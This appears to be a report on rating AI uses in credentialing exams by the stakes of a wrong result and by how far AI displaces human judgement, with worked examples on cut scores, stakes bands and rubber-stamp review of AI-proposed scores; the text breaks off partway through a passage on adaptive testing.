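# Classifying AI uses in high-stakes credentialing by stakes and decision impact

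## Credentialing decisions and where AI enters them

A credentialing body is an organisation that licenses or certifies people to show that they are competent in an occupation or skill. Examples include state boards that license physical therapists and private institutes that certify radiologists or IT technicians. This report does not cover hospitals' checks of clinicians' qualifications, which are also called "credentialing". Many credentialing bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI), for instance to draft exam questions, watch for cheating or propose scores. These uses differ widely in how much harm an error could do and how much human judgement they displace, so one set of safeguards will not suit them all.

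### Licensure and certification

Licensure is government permission to practise an occupation, and practising without it is illegal. Certification is a credential that a person can display, usually issued by a private body. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence, whose wording appears in the American Nurses Association's *Credentialing Definitions*, defines certification as a voluntary process in which a non-governmental body grants time-limited recognition to someone who has met predetermined, standardised criteria. A person without the certificate may in principle still do the work, but may not use the credential.

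US states do not always follow these definitions. Many call their licensing "certification", according to the Psychiatric Rehabilitation Association's *What is the Difference Between Certification and Licensure?*, and some grant the right to practise based on a certificate. Legal effect is a better guide than the name. The National Registry of EMTs' *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure* treats any authorisation that works as a legal permit as a licence, whatever a state calls it. The Registry is a private non-profit that certifies emergency medical technicians, while state offices license them. The Registry says its certificate identifies qualified people for the public, state licensing agencies and employers. A candidate may therefore need to pass a private exam to work lawfully, even though the organisation that runs it has no legal power over anyone.

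### One candidate's path

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. Its third edition, *Conformity assessment* (2026), divides the certification process into application, assessment, decision, recertification and the issue of certificates, and adds requirements on AI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Certification Programs* (2025), from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA), a US accreditor of certification programmes, divides the process more finely and sets out what AI may do at each step. NCCA permits a wider range of AI uses than most certification bodies have adopted.

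Much of what shapes Dana's result happens before she applies. The body first does a job analysis to find out which tasks sonographers perform and what they need to know, usually by surveying practitioners, and it weights each exam topic. AI can sift the job data and summarise the findings. NCCA accepts this as a supplement, but practitioners must still supply the essential input and people must decide the final weights.

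Next, experts write the questions and other experts review them. AI now produces first drafts for some of these writers. The American Board of Genetic Counseling (ABGC) is introducing a drafting tool through its exam vendor, and its own experts still make the final decision on every question. Someone then assembles the questions into test forms, the sets of questions that candidates answer. The conference session *From Pilot to Practice* covered a tool that assembles forms and checks for questions too similar to appear on the same form. In two pilots, a credentialing body ran the tool's forms alongside forms built by psychometricians (specialists in measuring ability), and a third-party analysis found that they performed comparably.

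The body must also set a cut score, the lowest passing score. A panel of experts typically recommends one after judging how a barely competent practitioner would do on the questions. NCCA lets AI analyse performance data and suggest an adjustment, provided experts critically assess the suggestion.

An exam samples only part of what a person can do, so some results will be wrong wherever the cut score is set. These errors are either false passes, where someone who is not competent passes, or false fails, where someone competent fails. In an invented example, 1,000 people take Dana's exam, of whom 800 are competent and 200 are not.

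| Cut score (out of 100) | Competent, pass | Competent, fail (false fail) | Not competent, pass (false pass) | Not competent, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 760 | 40 | 30 | 170 |
| 75 | 710 | 90 | 10 | 190 |

Raising the cut score by five points prevents 20 false passes and causes 50 more false fails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an incompetent sonographer can do to patients, compared with the harm a wrongful fail does to a candidate's career. The error rate also depends on the denominator. At a cut score of 70, the 30 false passes are 15% of the people who are not competent, but less than 4% of the 790 who pass. A real credentialing body has to estimate the errors in this table from other evidence, because nobody knows for certain which candidates are competent.

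The example also shows that a small scoring error changes the decision only for candidates near the passing score. If an AI system marks two points too generously, a candidate who deserved 90 gets 92 and still passes, but a candidate who deserved 69 gets 71 and passes instead of failing.

Dana now applies, and the body checks that she has the required training or experience. A chatbot may answer her questions at this stage. NCCA wants a clear disclaimer that the chatbot's answers are general information, not official certification decisions, and a qualified person available if she disputes an answer.

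On the day of the exam, a proctor, or invigilator, supervises the candidate in the room or over a video link. AI software can flag irregularities, such as a second face on camera, for the proctor to review. NCCA requires human proctors and does not allow AI to end or invalidate an exam on its own. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), was more permissive. A note in the draft allowed remote invigilation by an autonomous system that met the standard's other requirements.

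Scoring comes next. Multiple-choice answers need only a key, but essays and practical tasks require judgement, and AI can propose a preliminary score for them. NCCA requires audits and validation by qualified people before pass/fail results become final, but it does not require a person to check every score.

After Dana is scored, the certification body must still decide whether she has met all its requirements. Under the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17024, it may not delegate that decision. AI may help evaluate her performance, but NCCA does not allow it to determine her certification status independently.

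If Dana fails, she can appeal the decision to the certification body. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certification bodies under ISO/IEC 17024, and its webinar *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024* includes appeals handling among the areas that AI may affect. A modest example would be summarising the case file for the human reviewer. If she passes, her certificate will expire after a fixed term, and to renew it she will have to show that she is still competent. AI can then help evaluate a portfolio of her work or her continuing education record.

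### How far adoption has gone

Few of these steps have good figures on AI use. ANSI's *Preliminary Findings from the Use of AI in Certification of Persons* gives the earliest useful count, covering 31 representatives of ANAB-accredited bodies who attended a conference in 2024. ANSI's *Global Trends in the Certification of Persons* records 90 such bodies that year. Roughly half of the 31 reported some use of AI, and three quarters of those users applied it to less than 5% of their activities. Administrative work was the most common use at 70%, followed by question writing at 40%, with job analysis and remote proctoring at 20% each. These must be shares of the users, since only about half the group used AI, so 40% is about six organisations.

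The e-Assessment Association's *AI in Assessment* (2026) is based on a larger survey from 2025. Among respondents other than technology vendors, 44.4% said that their organisation used AI in assessment, 43.1% planned to and 12.5% had no plans. Of those already using it, 68.8% described themselves as just starting out. The 44.4% is not a rate for credentialing bodies, because half of these respondents worked in colleges, universities or vocational education and only 23.6% in professional certification. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 72, which would mean about 17 people worked in certification.

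The e-Assessment Association found that organisations used AI most for generating questions, marking and analysing data, and far less for identifying or invigilating candidates. Neither the association nor ANSI gives a figure for AI in setting cut scores or in appeals, so the accreditors' lists show little more than possible uses for those steps.

Statements from individual bodies conflict. ABGC has chosen to draft questions with AI, while the American Board of Radiology has banned generative AI for producing exam content, including images. *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* (Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, 2026) announced the ban, along with an "inviolable requirement" that people remain responsible for scores and certification decisions. The board remains open to pilots in low-risk areas.

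Scheer (2025) wrote in *AI and the Bar Exam* that, as of summer 2025, the National Conference of Bar Examiners had not used AI in the questions or scoring of any live exam. It had tried out a first set of questions written jointly by AI and people, and had told participants that these were experimental. Scheer promised jurisdictions at least a year's notice before any live use.

*Measuring What Matters*, an April 2026 post by the credential research organisation Workcred with the IT certifier CompTIA, gives a mixed account of AI pilots at credentialing bodies. Some stopped using AI to write questions but kept it for generating ideas and finding research, which experts then refine. Workcred concluded that AI had not yet taken over any significant part of most bodies' development work. This fits the survey figures. Interest is wide, but the uses that credentialing bodies describe are mostly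 for question drafting and routine tasks, which are far removed from the pass/fail decision.

### Classifying uses, not products

Suppose Dana's certifier buys one platform that drafts questions, flags suspicious behaviour during the exam and scores essays. A single risk rating would not suit all three uses, because their errors have different consequences. The certifier can discard a bad draft question before any candidate sees it. A bad flag affects one candidate, perhaps in the middle of her exam, and a bad essay score can move her above or below the cut score. A rating strict enough for essay scoring would impose needless checks on question drafting, while a rating suited to drafting would leave essay scoring with almost no safeguards.

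We should therefore classify each AI use, meaning one AI function doing one job in one assessment. The definition includes the assessment because the same function can be harmless in one and unacceptable in another. *Next-Gen Credentialing AI, Human Oversight, and Content Creation*, from FSBPT, the federation of US physical therapy licensing boards, gives the example of video cases that AI has generated or enhanced. Uneven video quality might be tolerable in a practice exercise for students, but not in a high-stakes exam.

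Product lists also miss much of what staff do. When the e-Assessment Association asked how people currently used AI, 51.9% of the answers were personal use of general tools such as ChatGPT, against 28.8% for a vendor's platform. If an expert pastes a question into a chatbot to get three plausible wrong answers, that use needs classifying even though nobody bought anything. The opposite mistake is to treat all exam software as AI. NCCA, for example, does not count conventional computer-adaptive testing as AI, because the software picks each question by predefined rules.

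Each AI use gets a rating on two scales. Stakes measure how serious the consequences of a wrong result are for the candidate and the public. The decision impact level measures how far the AI use displaces human judgement in reaching a result. No official standard contains the whole two-scale scheme. NCCA, for example, goes through its accreditation standards function by function and sets limits for each.

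Decision impact has four levels. In a generating use, the AI produces material, such as exam questions, that people approve before it affects any candidate. In a supporting use, the AI supplies information or alerts, and a person makes the judgement. In a recommending use, the AI proposes a specific score or outcome, which a person accepts or changes. In a deciding use, the AI's output becomes the score or outcome unless someone intervenes afterwards. On Dana's platform, the question drafting is generating, and the cheating flags are supporting as long as a proctor looks into each one. The essay scoring is recommending if an examiner considers each score before it counts, and deciding otherwise.

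## How to rate the stakes of an assessment

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are the main professional guidance on testing in the United States. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes them jointly with two other associations, the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The current edition is from 2014. The *Standards* define a high-stakes test as one whose results have "important, direct consequences for individuals, programs, or institutions involved in the testing", in the wording that Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary* takes from NCME. The results of a low-stakes test have only minor or indirect consequences.

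This definition, taken literally, leaves out a nurse's patients because they are not involved in the testing. Yet Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe protecting the public as the main reason most of these programmes exist. A stakes rating for a credential therefore has to include both harm to the public and loss to the candidate.

Stakes also depend on how people use a result, not on the questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment* illustrates this with school tests. A check on whether students are on track may be low-stakes, while an exit exam that decides who gets a diploma is high-stakes. If a certifier releases an old exam as a practice test, the same questions carry low stakes. All the AI uses in one assessment share its stakes rating, because the rating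 depends on how people use the result, not on the tool.

The three associations are revising the Standards. At their 2026 annual meeting, AERA and NCME invited comments on proposed changes to the chapters on developing, administering and scoring tests. According to NCME's *President’s Message* (2026) for June, the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn, and NCME's *President’s Message* (2026) for August still listed it as current work. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues found in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and automation. The 2014 definition applies until the new edition is published.

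### Six factors that raise stakes

The definition does not say how important a consequence has to be. Six factors help to decide, although no standard prescribes this list.

Candidates lose the most by failing when the law requires the credential for their work. Those who fail a voluntary certification exam may lose only a title or an advantage over other applicants. Margolis and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of US workers are in licensed occupations, which in many states include barbers, auctioneers and security guards as well as doctors and lawyers.

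The harm from a false pass depends on the work and on who would notice the problem. Margolis and colleagues warn that incompetent practitioners in architecture, aviation, healthcare and law can do lasting harm, and that the public may be unable to judge competence in technical fields. An employer who supervises new staff closely may catch a false pass within weeks, but a client who hires someone working alone may find out only after the damage is done.

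False fails are usually easier to reverse than false passes. A candidate who is wrongly failed has a reason to complain, and can appeal or try again. Nobody appeals a false pass, so it may stay hidden until something goes wrong. The credentialing body can then withdraw the credential, but that does not undo any injury already caused.

The stakes also depend on how long candidates must wait for a retake and how much it costs. A false fail is a nuisance if they can retake the exam the next day for free, but it could cost someone six months' wages if the exam runs twice a year.

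Allowing more retakes makes each false fail less serious, but it also increases the number of false passes. In the sonography example above, 15% of candidates who were not competent passed at a cut score of 70. If every attempt gave them the same independent chance, about 39% would pass within three attempts (1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39). The share of competent candidates who had still not passed would fall from 5% to almost zero. Real attempts are not independent, because people bring much the same knowledge each time, so the rise in false passes would probably be smaller.

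The number of people affected matters because an AI system can repeat the same error across every candidate. A scoring fault that reverses 1% of results produces 2 wrong results among 200 candidates and 500 among 50,000. But a small number should not lower the rating, because losing a livelihood is just as serious in a specialty that examines 20 people a year.

Other evidence can lower the stakes of an exam, depending on how the credentialing body combines the two. Credentialing bodies typically also require education and experience, according to Margolis and colleagues. If a strong work record can make up for a weak exam score, a scoring error may not change the outcome. If candidates must meet each requirement separately, as in medical licensing, a good record does not help someone who fails the exam because of a scoring error. The other requirements still give some protection against false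 passes, because an incompetent candidate must also get through the training.

### Rating false passes and false fails separately

A credentialing body should rate false passes and false fails separately, because one can be far more serious than the other. Margolis and colleagues describe a case in Utah, where a licensing board ordered a hair braider to stop working without a licence. A court ruled that African hair braiding fell outside the board's interest in protecting the public. Under such a requirement, a false pass would do customers little harm, while a false fail would stop someone from earning a living.

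A test can also have low stakes for the people who take it but high stakes for others. For example, a hospital might require its staff to pass a short annual test on using a defibrillator, and let anyone who fails retake it for free that afternoon. Someone who is wrongly failed loses an hour, but a patient could die if someone who can't use a defibrillator is wrongly passed.

The overall rating should be the higher of the two ratings. Averaging them would let the minor burden of a retake offset a patient's death. The body should still record both, because they show which AI errors matter most. For the defibrillator test, the main danger is an AI scorer that marks too generously. For the braiding licence, it is one that marks too harshly, or a false cheating flag that voids an innocent candidate's result.

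A high failure rate is a reason to look closely at false fails. The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that opposes much occupational licensing, argues in *Questionable Burdens* that written exams can be a problem for people who know the material but face a language barrier or take tests badly. In 2015, at least 40% of first-time candidates failed the written trade exams for eight Florida contractor occupations. These figures do not show how many of them were competent.

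### Low, medium and high bands

The factors are easier to apply if a body sorts its assessments into a few bands. Martin Melconian has published a three-band model through the e-Assessment Association. He has a commercial interest, as he founded Globebyte, a consultancy that integrates AI systems for credentialing bodies. His model is not a standard. Globebyte's *Credentialing and the EU AI Act* (2026) calls it "my operating model" and distinguishes high stakes from "high-risk", a legal category in the Act. Melconian's *AI Governance for Credentialing* (2026), published three months earlier, sets out the same bands with somewhat different controls.

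In the table, formative feedback means comments that help a learner improve, and a micro-credential is a short award for a narrow skill. The audit pack is a file that includes validity evidence, monitoring plans, records of overrides and plans for handling incidents.

| Band | Examples | Controls in May 2026 (Melconian) | Controls in August 2026 (Globebyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Practice tests, formative feedback | Transparency, data protection, logging, written rationale for the rating | Transparency, basic quality assurance, logging, written rationale for the rating |
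| Medium | Micro-credentials, modular components | Risk assessment, structured human review, change control when models or vendors update | Stronger bias monitoring, structured human review, documented treatment of risks |
| High | Licensure, chartered status, regulated practice | Risk file for each use, human authority to override or stop the AI, monitoring, evidence that can survive an audit | Full audit pack, human authority that can stand up in an appeal |

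The differences between the two versions suggest the controls are still one practitioner's developing judgement. A body that adopts the model could combine both lists. For example, change control for medium-stakes uses appears only in the May list but is worth keeping, because a vendor's update can shift scores without warning.

The model sorts assessments mainly by type, which works for clear cases but not for all. Micro-credentials vary widely, and Margolis and colleagues find little consensus on quality standards for them. Modular components are also hard to place in a single band. If candidates must pass a module to get a licence, a false fail on it blocks them just as a false fail on the whole exam would, so the module should get the same rating as the licence.

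Yao (2026), in *What Does the Credential Still Certify?*, sorts student work into two tiers by its weight in decisions about progression or certification. Low-stakes work is formative and does not determine those decisions by itself, while higher-stakes work carries substantial weight in them. This academic proposal covers students' use of AI rather than the credentialing body's, but it also scales safeguards to stakes. Yao suggests that a clear statement of AI use or a short reflective memo may be enough for low-stakes work. Higher-stakes credentials may need secure demonstrations, oral defences for a sample of students, and independent appeals.

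Yao's test handles the licensing module correctly, because the module can decide the outcome. But weight alone would put the final exam for a spreadsheet badge in the same tier as a nursing exam, since each decides whether the candidate gets the credential. Yao partly addresses this by also considering public risk when deciding what students may delegate to AI in a high-stakes credential. A credentialing body therefore needs to consider both how much the result decides and how much harm a wrong result would cause.

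### Three worked ratings

The following illustrative ratings cover a free online practice test, a software company's micro-credential in using its own database product, and a nursing licence exam that every applicant must pass.

| Factor | Practice test | Software micro-credential | Nursing licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to the candidate | Misleading feedback | A weaker job application | No right to work as a nurse |
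| Public harm from a false pass | None directly | Faulty work that colleagues can usually catch | Injury or death of patients |
| Reversibility | Complete | Good, since an employer can retrain the person | Poor for patients, partial for candidates |
| Retake | Immediate and free | Two-week wait and a modest fee | A fee and weeks without a nurse's income |
| People affected | Many, but only slightly | Thousands of candidates and their employers | Many candidates and all their patients |
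| Other evidence | The real exam still decides | Interviews and work experience | Nursing education, which cannot replace a pass |
| Rating | Low | Medium | High |

One severe and irreversible consequence is enough for a high rating, however mild the others are, so the body should not rate the stakes by adding up points for these factors.

The practice test is low-stakes only while nobody bases a decision on it. If a training school required students to score 80% on it before taking the real exam, a wrong score could delay a student's career. The micro-credential is the hardest of the three to rate. A medium rating is reasonable while employers treat it as one item on a CV, but would be too low if a hospital relied on it to choose who maintains its patient records.

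A candidate's years of nursing education are a weak reason to lower the stakes rating of the nursing licence exam. Margolis and colleagues report a common argument that training programmes have financial reasons to keep students who are not competent. An independent exam exists partly to catch such students.

### When employers start to require a voluntary certificate

Suppose Dana's sonography certificate is voluntary at launch. About 300 people take the exam each year. Hospitals count a pass in an applicant's favour but also run their own skills tests, and the certifier rates the stakes as medium.

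Five years later, most hospitals in the region hire only certified sonographers, and several have dropped their own tests because the certificate seems to make them unnecessary. The exam and its AI scoring haven't changed, but the rating should rise to high because both kinds of error are now more serious. A false fail shuts Dana out of most local jobs, and a false pass can let an unqualified sonographer work with patients without a second check.

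Margolis and colleagues note that an employer requirement can be seen as making a voluntary certification mandatory. They also discuss *Gulino v. Board of Education* (2002), in which a New York court treated a licensing requirement for teachers as, in effect, an employment test. Working teachers without certification had lost their jobs or missed promotions or full-time posts because of their test results. Insurers can also raise the stakes of a medical credential by requiring it for treatment or linking payment rates to it.

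Stakes can change in other ways over a credential's life. In an emergency, a licensing board may grant provisional licences and require an exam later, so anyone who fails can lose a job they already have. Stakes can also fall, as when a state repeals a licensing requirement but the exam is still offered for an optional certificate.

When an assessment's rating goes up, existing certificate holders also pose a problem because they passed under lighter checks, and employers now rely on their results for more than the certifier planned. Reassessing everyone may be impractical, but the certifier could ask experts to rescore a sample of recent exams near the cut score and check whether AI scoring changed any outcomes.

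### Objections to rating your own stakes

A credentialing body cannot control how others use its credential. A hospital, for example, can start requiring a certificate without telling the issuer, which would make the issuer's rating out of date. Even so, rating only the intended use would let bodies ignore consequences they know about.

A better rule is to rate the uses the credentialing body knows of or could easily discover. It can ask candidates at registration why they are taking the exam, read job advertisements, and note when an appeal mentions a lost job. It can also tell employers which uses its evidence does not support. But such a warning means little if the body also uses its marketing to urge employers to require the certificate.

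Margolis and colleagues recommend evaluating additional uses before they begin. A body can do this when it proposes a new use, but not when an employer adopts one on its own. Some candidates will then take the exam with too few safeguards until the body adds more, and no rating procedure can entirely prevent this.

The body also has an incentive to rate the stakes low, because a higher rating requires more staff time and more evidence. Margolis and colleagues observe that professional associations have an interest in sustaining their membership and the perceived value of their credentials. They add that conflicts of interest are harder to control where several providers offer competing certifications. A provider that rates honestly may also bear costs that its rivals avoid.

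A written rationale makes a low rating easier to challenge. Globebyte requires one even for low-stakes uses, and Melconian says that a five-minute risk note is better than no record. The rationale should give facts that a reviewer can check for each factor. For example, "In our March survey, 4% of candidates said that an employer required the certificate" gives a reviewer more to check than "Low stakes because the certificate is voluntary."

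Because the body writes its own rationale, it still has an incentive to understate the stakes. Someone outside the department that pays for the AI should therefore approve the rating, and missing information should count towards the higher band. The reviewer can also compare the rating with the body's advertising, since a body that tells candidates its certificate is essential to their careers cannot plausibly call the exam low-stakes.

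The body should review the rating every year, and sooner if a regulator or large employer adopts the credential or if the retake rules change. It can also set a threshold that triggers a new review, such as 25% of candidates reporting that an employer requires the credential. Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but setting it in advance makes it harder for the body to explain away a change in the stakes.

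## How to rate how far AI displaces human judgement

All the AI uses in one assessment share its stakes rating, but each has its own decision impact level, which depends on what people do with the AI's output.

### What separates the four levels

| Level | What goes in | What comes out | Who forms the judgement | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | Topic outlines, reference texts, instructions | Draft questions or other exam material | Experts who approve or reject the material | The draft goes unused |
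| Supporting | Evidence about a candidate, such as video or an essay | Information or an alert | A person who examines the evidence | The alert has no effect |
| Recommending | Evidence about a candidate | A specific score or outcome | A person who accepts or changes the proposal | The candidate has no result yet |
| Deciding | Evidence about a candidate | A specific score or outcome | Nobody, unless someone steps in afterwards | The output becomes the result |

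Recommending and deciding have the same inputs and outputs, so they differ only in the last two columns. If the software holds Dana's essay score for 48 hours and then releases it whether or not an examiner has looked at it, the software is deciding, because her score becomes final if nobody does anything.

A right of appeal does not lower the level. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that a person must be involved before the organisation applies a decision, while the decision can still change (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The ICO's counterexample is a bank whose system sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. An appeals panel may correct Dana's score a month later, but the AI has still decided the scores of everyone who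 did not appeal.

One AI use can work at two levels. NCCA wants a person to review adverse decisions before they become final, but accepts periodic sampling as an audit of AI-assisted decisions in general. A credentialing body could therefore have examiners check every proposed fail and release most proposed passes unchecked. The AI would then recommend fails but decide most passes. The body should record both levels and apply the safeguards for deciding to the passes, because nobody appeals a pass given in error.

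Cheating alerts can have a similar effect. If proctors watch only the clips that the software flags, the software in effect clears all the other candidates, because nobody judges them. Its role is therefore supporting when it flags a candidate and deciding when it doesn't.

### The older model behind the levels

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for choosing which system functions to automate and how far. They separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. A designer can automate each one to a different degree.

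They rated decision selection on a ten-point scale that Sheridan had developed earlier with William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. From level 7 it acts without waiting, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

Three of the four credentialing levels fit this model fairly well. Supporting covers gathering and analysing information. Recommending corresponds to levels 4 and 5 of the decision scale. Deciding starts at level 6, where the 48-hour release belongs. Deciding usually includes acting on the decision, because the system also records the result.

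Generating content has no obvious place in the model, which describes a system that responds to a situation, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An AI that writes exam questions drafts them before there is any candidate to respond to.

The four levels are also coarser. Remote proctoring software may record an entire exam and pick out the suspicious moments, which automates gathering and analysis almost completely, but a person still makes every decision about cheating. The label "supporting" does not show how much that person relies on the software's selection. A credentialing body can record this in a short note beside the level, such as "supporting; proctor sees flagged clips only".

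Researchers disagree about how useful such models are. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a critique by the human factors researcher David Kaber, agreed that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They called for research to move from constrained, artificial settings to real operating environments. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach and argued that a modified version could answer some of Kaber's concerns. For a credentialing body, the dispute is a reason not to treat a level as a prediction of how reviewers will behave. A level such as "recommending" describes how the work is arranged, and only evidence about real reviewers can show whether they catch the AI's mistakes.

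Other writers classify systems by the human's role instead of the AI's. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) distinguish a human in the loop, who guides or corrects outputs as they arise, from a human on the loop, who monitors a system that runs by itself. These roughly match recommending and deciding. Their third term, human in command, means people keep ultimate authority over the system, which could be true at any of the four levels.

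### Questions for assigning a level

A body can assign a level by answering five questions in order. The sequence is a working method, not an official test.

1. **Does the output concern a particular candidate?** If not, and experts approve it before any candidate sees it, the use is generating.
2. **Does the output name a score or an outcome?** If not, the use is supporting.
3. **Does the output take effect by default?** If so, the use is deciding.
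4. **Does the reviewer see the original evidence?** If not, treat the use as deciding.
5. **Does the reviewer have the time, skill and authority to depart from the output?** If all three are present, the use is recommending. Otherwise, treat it as deciding.

The first question has two exceptions. If AI writes new questions during the exam, no expert can approve them in time, so the AI is deciding what the candidate must answer. A cut score proposed by AI also concerns no particular candidate, but it determines whether candidates near it pass. The AI is recommending if a panel considers the score, and deciding if software applies it automatically.

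The answer to the second question depends on what the reviewer sees, not on what the vendor calls the tool. A tool that highlights the passages in Dana's essay where she discusses image quality is supporting. If the vendor adds "Estimated score: 62", the tool is recommending. An alert that reads "98% likely to be cheating" is also recommending because it names an outcome, whereas "second voice detected at 10:42" gives the proctor something to investigate.

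The fourth question matters because an examiner who sees only a score and the AI's summary can't check either one against what Dana wrote. The examiner can only check whether the score and the summary agree.

The ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement largely overlap with the last two questions. Reviewers should take the relevant data into account, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to alter the decision. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, so it does not accept occasional spot checks. NCCA likewise makes staff responsible for understanding what a system can and cannot do, and for overriding it when necessary.

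Authority is the hardest of these to judge from a policy document. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe it as the independence to question and challenge AI outputs. An examiner may have that independence under the policy, but accepting a score may take one click while changing it requires a written justification countersigned by a manager. In *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, a set of slides from Australia's national science agency, Zhu observes that people "may have discretion but no real choices".

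Arrangements in which people and the AI work separately can be harder to rate. Zhu describes a system for evaluating documents that keeps the two independent, partly because people's attitudes to automation can make the combination perform worse than the AI alone. A certifier could copy this by having an examiner score Dana's essay without seeing the AI's score. If a large difference between the two scores only sends the essay to another examiner, the AI is supporting, because people produce every score that counts. If the software averages the two scores, the AI decides half of Dana's mark and nobody considers whether that half is right. The cautious choice is to rate this use as deciding and note that the human score limits the AI's effect.

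### A reviewer who approves 400 scores in an hour

The stated level is the one written in the policy, and the actual level is the one the AI works at in practice. Suppose a certifier's policy is that AI proposes essay scores and an examiner reviews each one, so the stated level is recommending. But the system's records show that one examiner approved 400 proposed scores in an hour.

At 400 scores in an hour, she had nine seconds for each. If the essays are 500 words long and she reads 250 words a minute, reading one takes two minutes and reading all 400 takes more than 13 hours, without counting any time to consider the scores. She could have read at most 30 essays in that hour, so the AI decided the scores of at least 370 candidates without anyone checking them against the essays.

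No single minimum review time suits every task. Nine seconds would be less alarming for a one-word answer, which an examiner can check in that time. A credentialing body can set a minimum for each task by timing experienced examiners on the same material without AI.

The certifier now has to change either the practice or the classification. It could pay for the 13 hours, or it could ask the examiner to read only the essays with scores close to the cut score. If there are 60 of those, the reading takes two hours, and the certifier would classify the AI as recommending for 60 candidates and deciding for 340. That may be a sensible use of examiners' time, but the certifier then has to justify letting AI decide the 340, and it cannot cite human review because no examiner read those essays.

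The ICO found a similar gap in recruitment after speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports the ICO's conclusion that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. This shows that organisations can misjudge the level of their own systems without meaning to mislead anyone. However, thirty employers are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and none of this evidence comes from credentialing.

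Other bodies may find it convenient to have a reviewer in name only. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, objected in comments on ICO draft guidance that rules limited to decisions without meaningful human involvement leave a "massive loophole" when a person acts solely on the system's conclusion. A body can close that loophole in its own scheme by rating how far the AI actually displaces human judgement, although its legal obligations are a separate matter.

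### Signs of a shift and reasons to reclassify

The actual level of displacement can rise while the policy stays the same. *Automation*, a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, warns that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and that less active involvement may slow their responses and erode their skills. An examiner who reads every essay in January may be skimming by June if the AI has rarely been wrong.

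Review time is the easiest sign to monitor. The median is more useful than the average, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds of very short ones. Recording whether the examiner opened the essay also helps.

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, is hard to interpret on its own. If an examiner changed 4 of 400 AI essay scores, her rate of 1% could mean that the AI is very accurate or that she is missing its errors. To find out which, the certifier can ask other examiners to score 50 of the essays without seeing the AI's scores. If they disagree substantially with the AI on 5 of the 50, or 10%, a careful reviewer would have changed about 40 of the 400.

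The estimate is rough, because 50 is a small sample and human examiners also disagree with each other. If two examiners normally disagree substantially on 8% of essays, most of the 10% is ordinary variation between examiners. The certifier should measure how often examiners disagree with each other before it blames either the AI or the reviewer.

A change in defaults can immediately change a use's level. A vendor might add an "approve all" button, fill in the AI's score before the examiner opens the essay, or release scores automatically when a deadline passes. Automatic release puts the use at the deciding level by definition. The other two changes leave the decision with the examiner but make it easier to approve without reading, so review times should be checked again after either one.

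NCCA provides a partial list of events that matter. Certification programmes must notify it of a "material change", which includes AI use that modifies how they develop, administer or evaluate exams. Using AI to write questions does not automatically count, but changes to review processes, expert involvement or validation methods may. NCCA wrote this rule for reporting to an accreditor, not for reclassification. A body can adapt it by repeating the five questions whenever:

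- the vendor or the body changes the model, the screen that reviewers see or any default
- the number of cases per reviewer rises sharply, or less experienced people take over the reviews
- staff start using an output for a new purpose, such as treating a study-feedback score as a reason to refuse a retake
- review times or override rates cross a limit that the body set in advance
- an appeal or complaint reveals a result that nobody examined

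Vendor updates can add AI features that the certification body may not have asked for, so they are easy to miss. Melconian (2026) warns in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, an article on the revised standard, that certification bodies remain accountable for an AI feature even if it arrived in a product update. A contract that requires the vendor to give notice of such changes gives the body time to classify them before they reach a candidate.

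### Why machine-scored multiple choice is different

Machines have scored multiple-choice exams for decades, and their totals become the results by default, without anyone looking at each paper. This would count as "deciding", the highest level, under the third question above, yet few people think a machine took over the examiners' judgement.

The usual explanation is that people made the judgement earlier. Experts set the answer key, and the credentialing body set the cut score. The machine then matches responses to the key and counts the correct ones. The ICO's 2026 draft supports this view. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the ICO considers that a person made the decision, even though a system accepts or rejects each card.

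Under the same draft, designing or building a system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before the system makes decisions about anyone. Earlier ICO material is stricter. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* gives a recruitment aptitude test with "pre-programmed algorithms and criteria" as an example of automated decision-making, and McDowell-Naylor (2025) used the same example in *When machines decide*, a set of slides for an ICO conference. A multiple-choice test with a fixed key and cut score could easily fit that description.

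NCCA draws its line at predefined rules, even where a method adapts to the candidate or involves chance. On that basis, its AI guidance excludes four established methods:

- traditional computer-adaptive testing, which picks each question in light of the candidate's earlier answers
- multi-stage testing, which does the same with blocks of questions
- linear on-the-fly testing, which assembles a separate fixed-length form for each candidate
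- automated test assembly, which selects questions to meet a set of requirements

Adaptive testing shows what a predefined rule looks like. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the candidate's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

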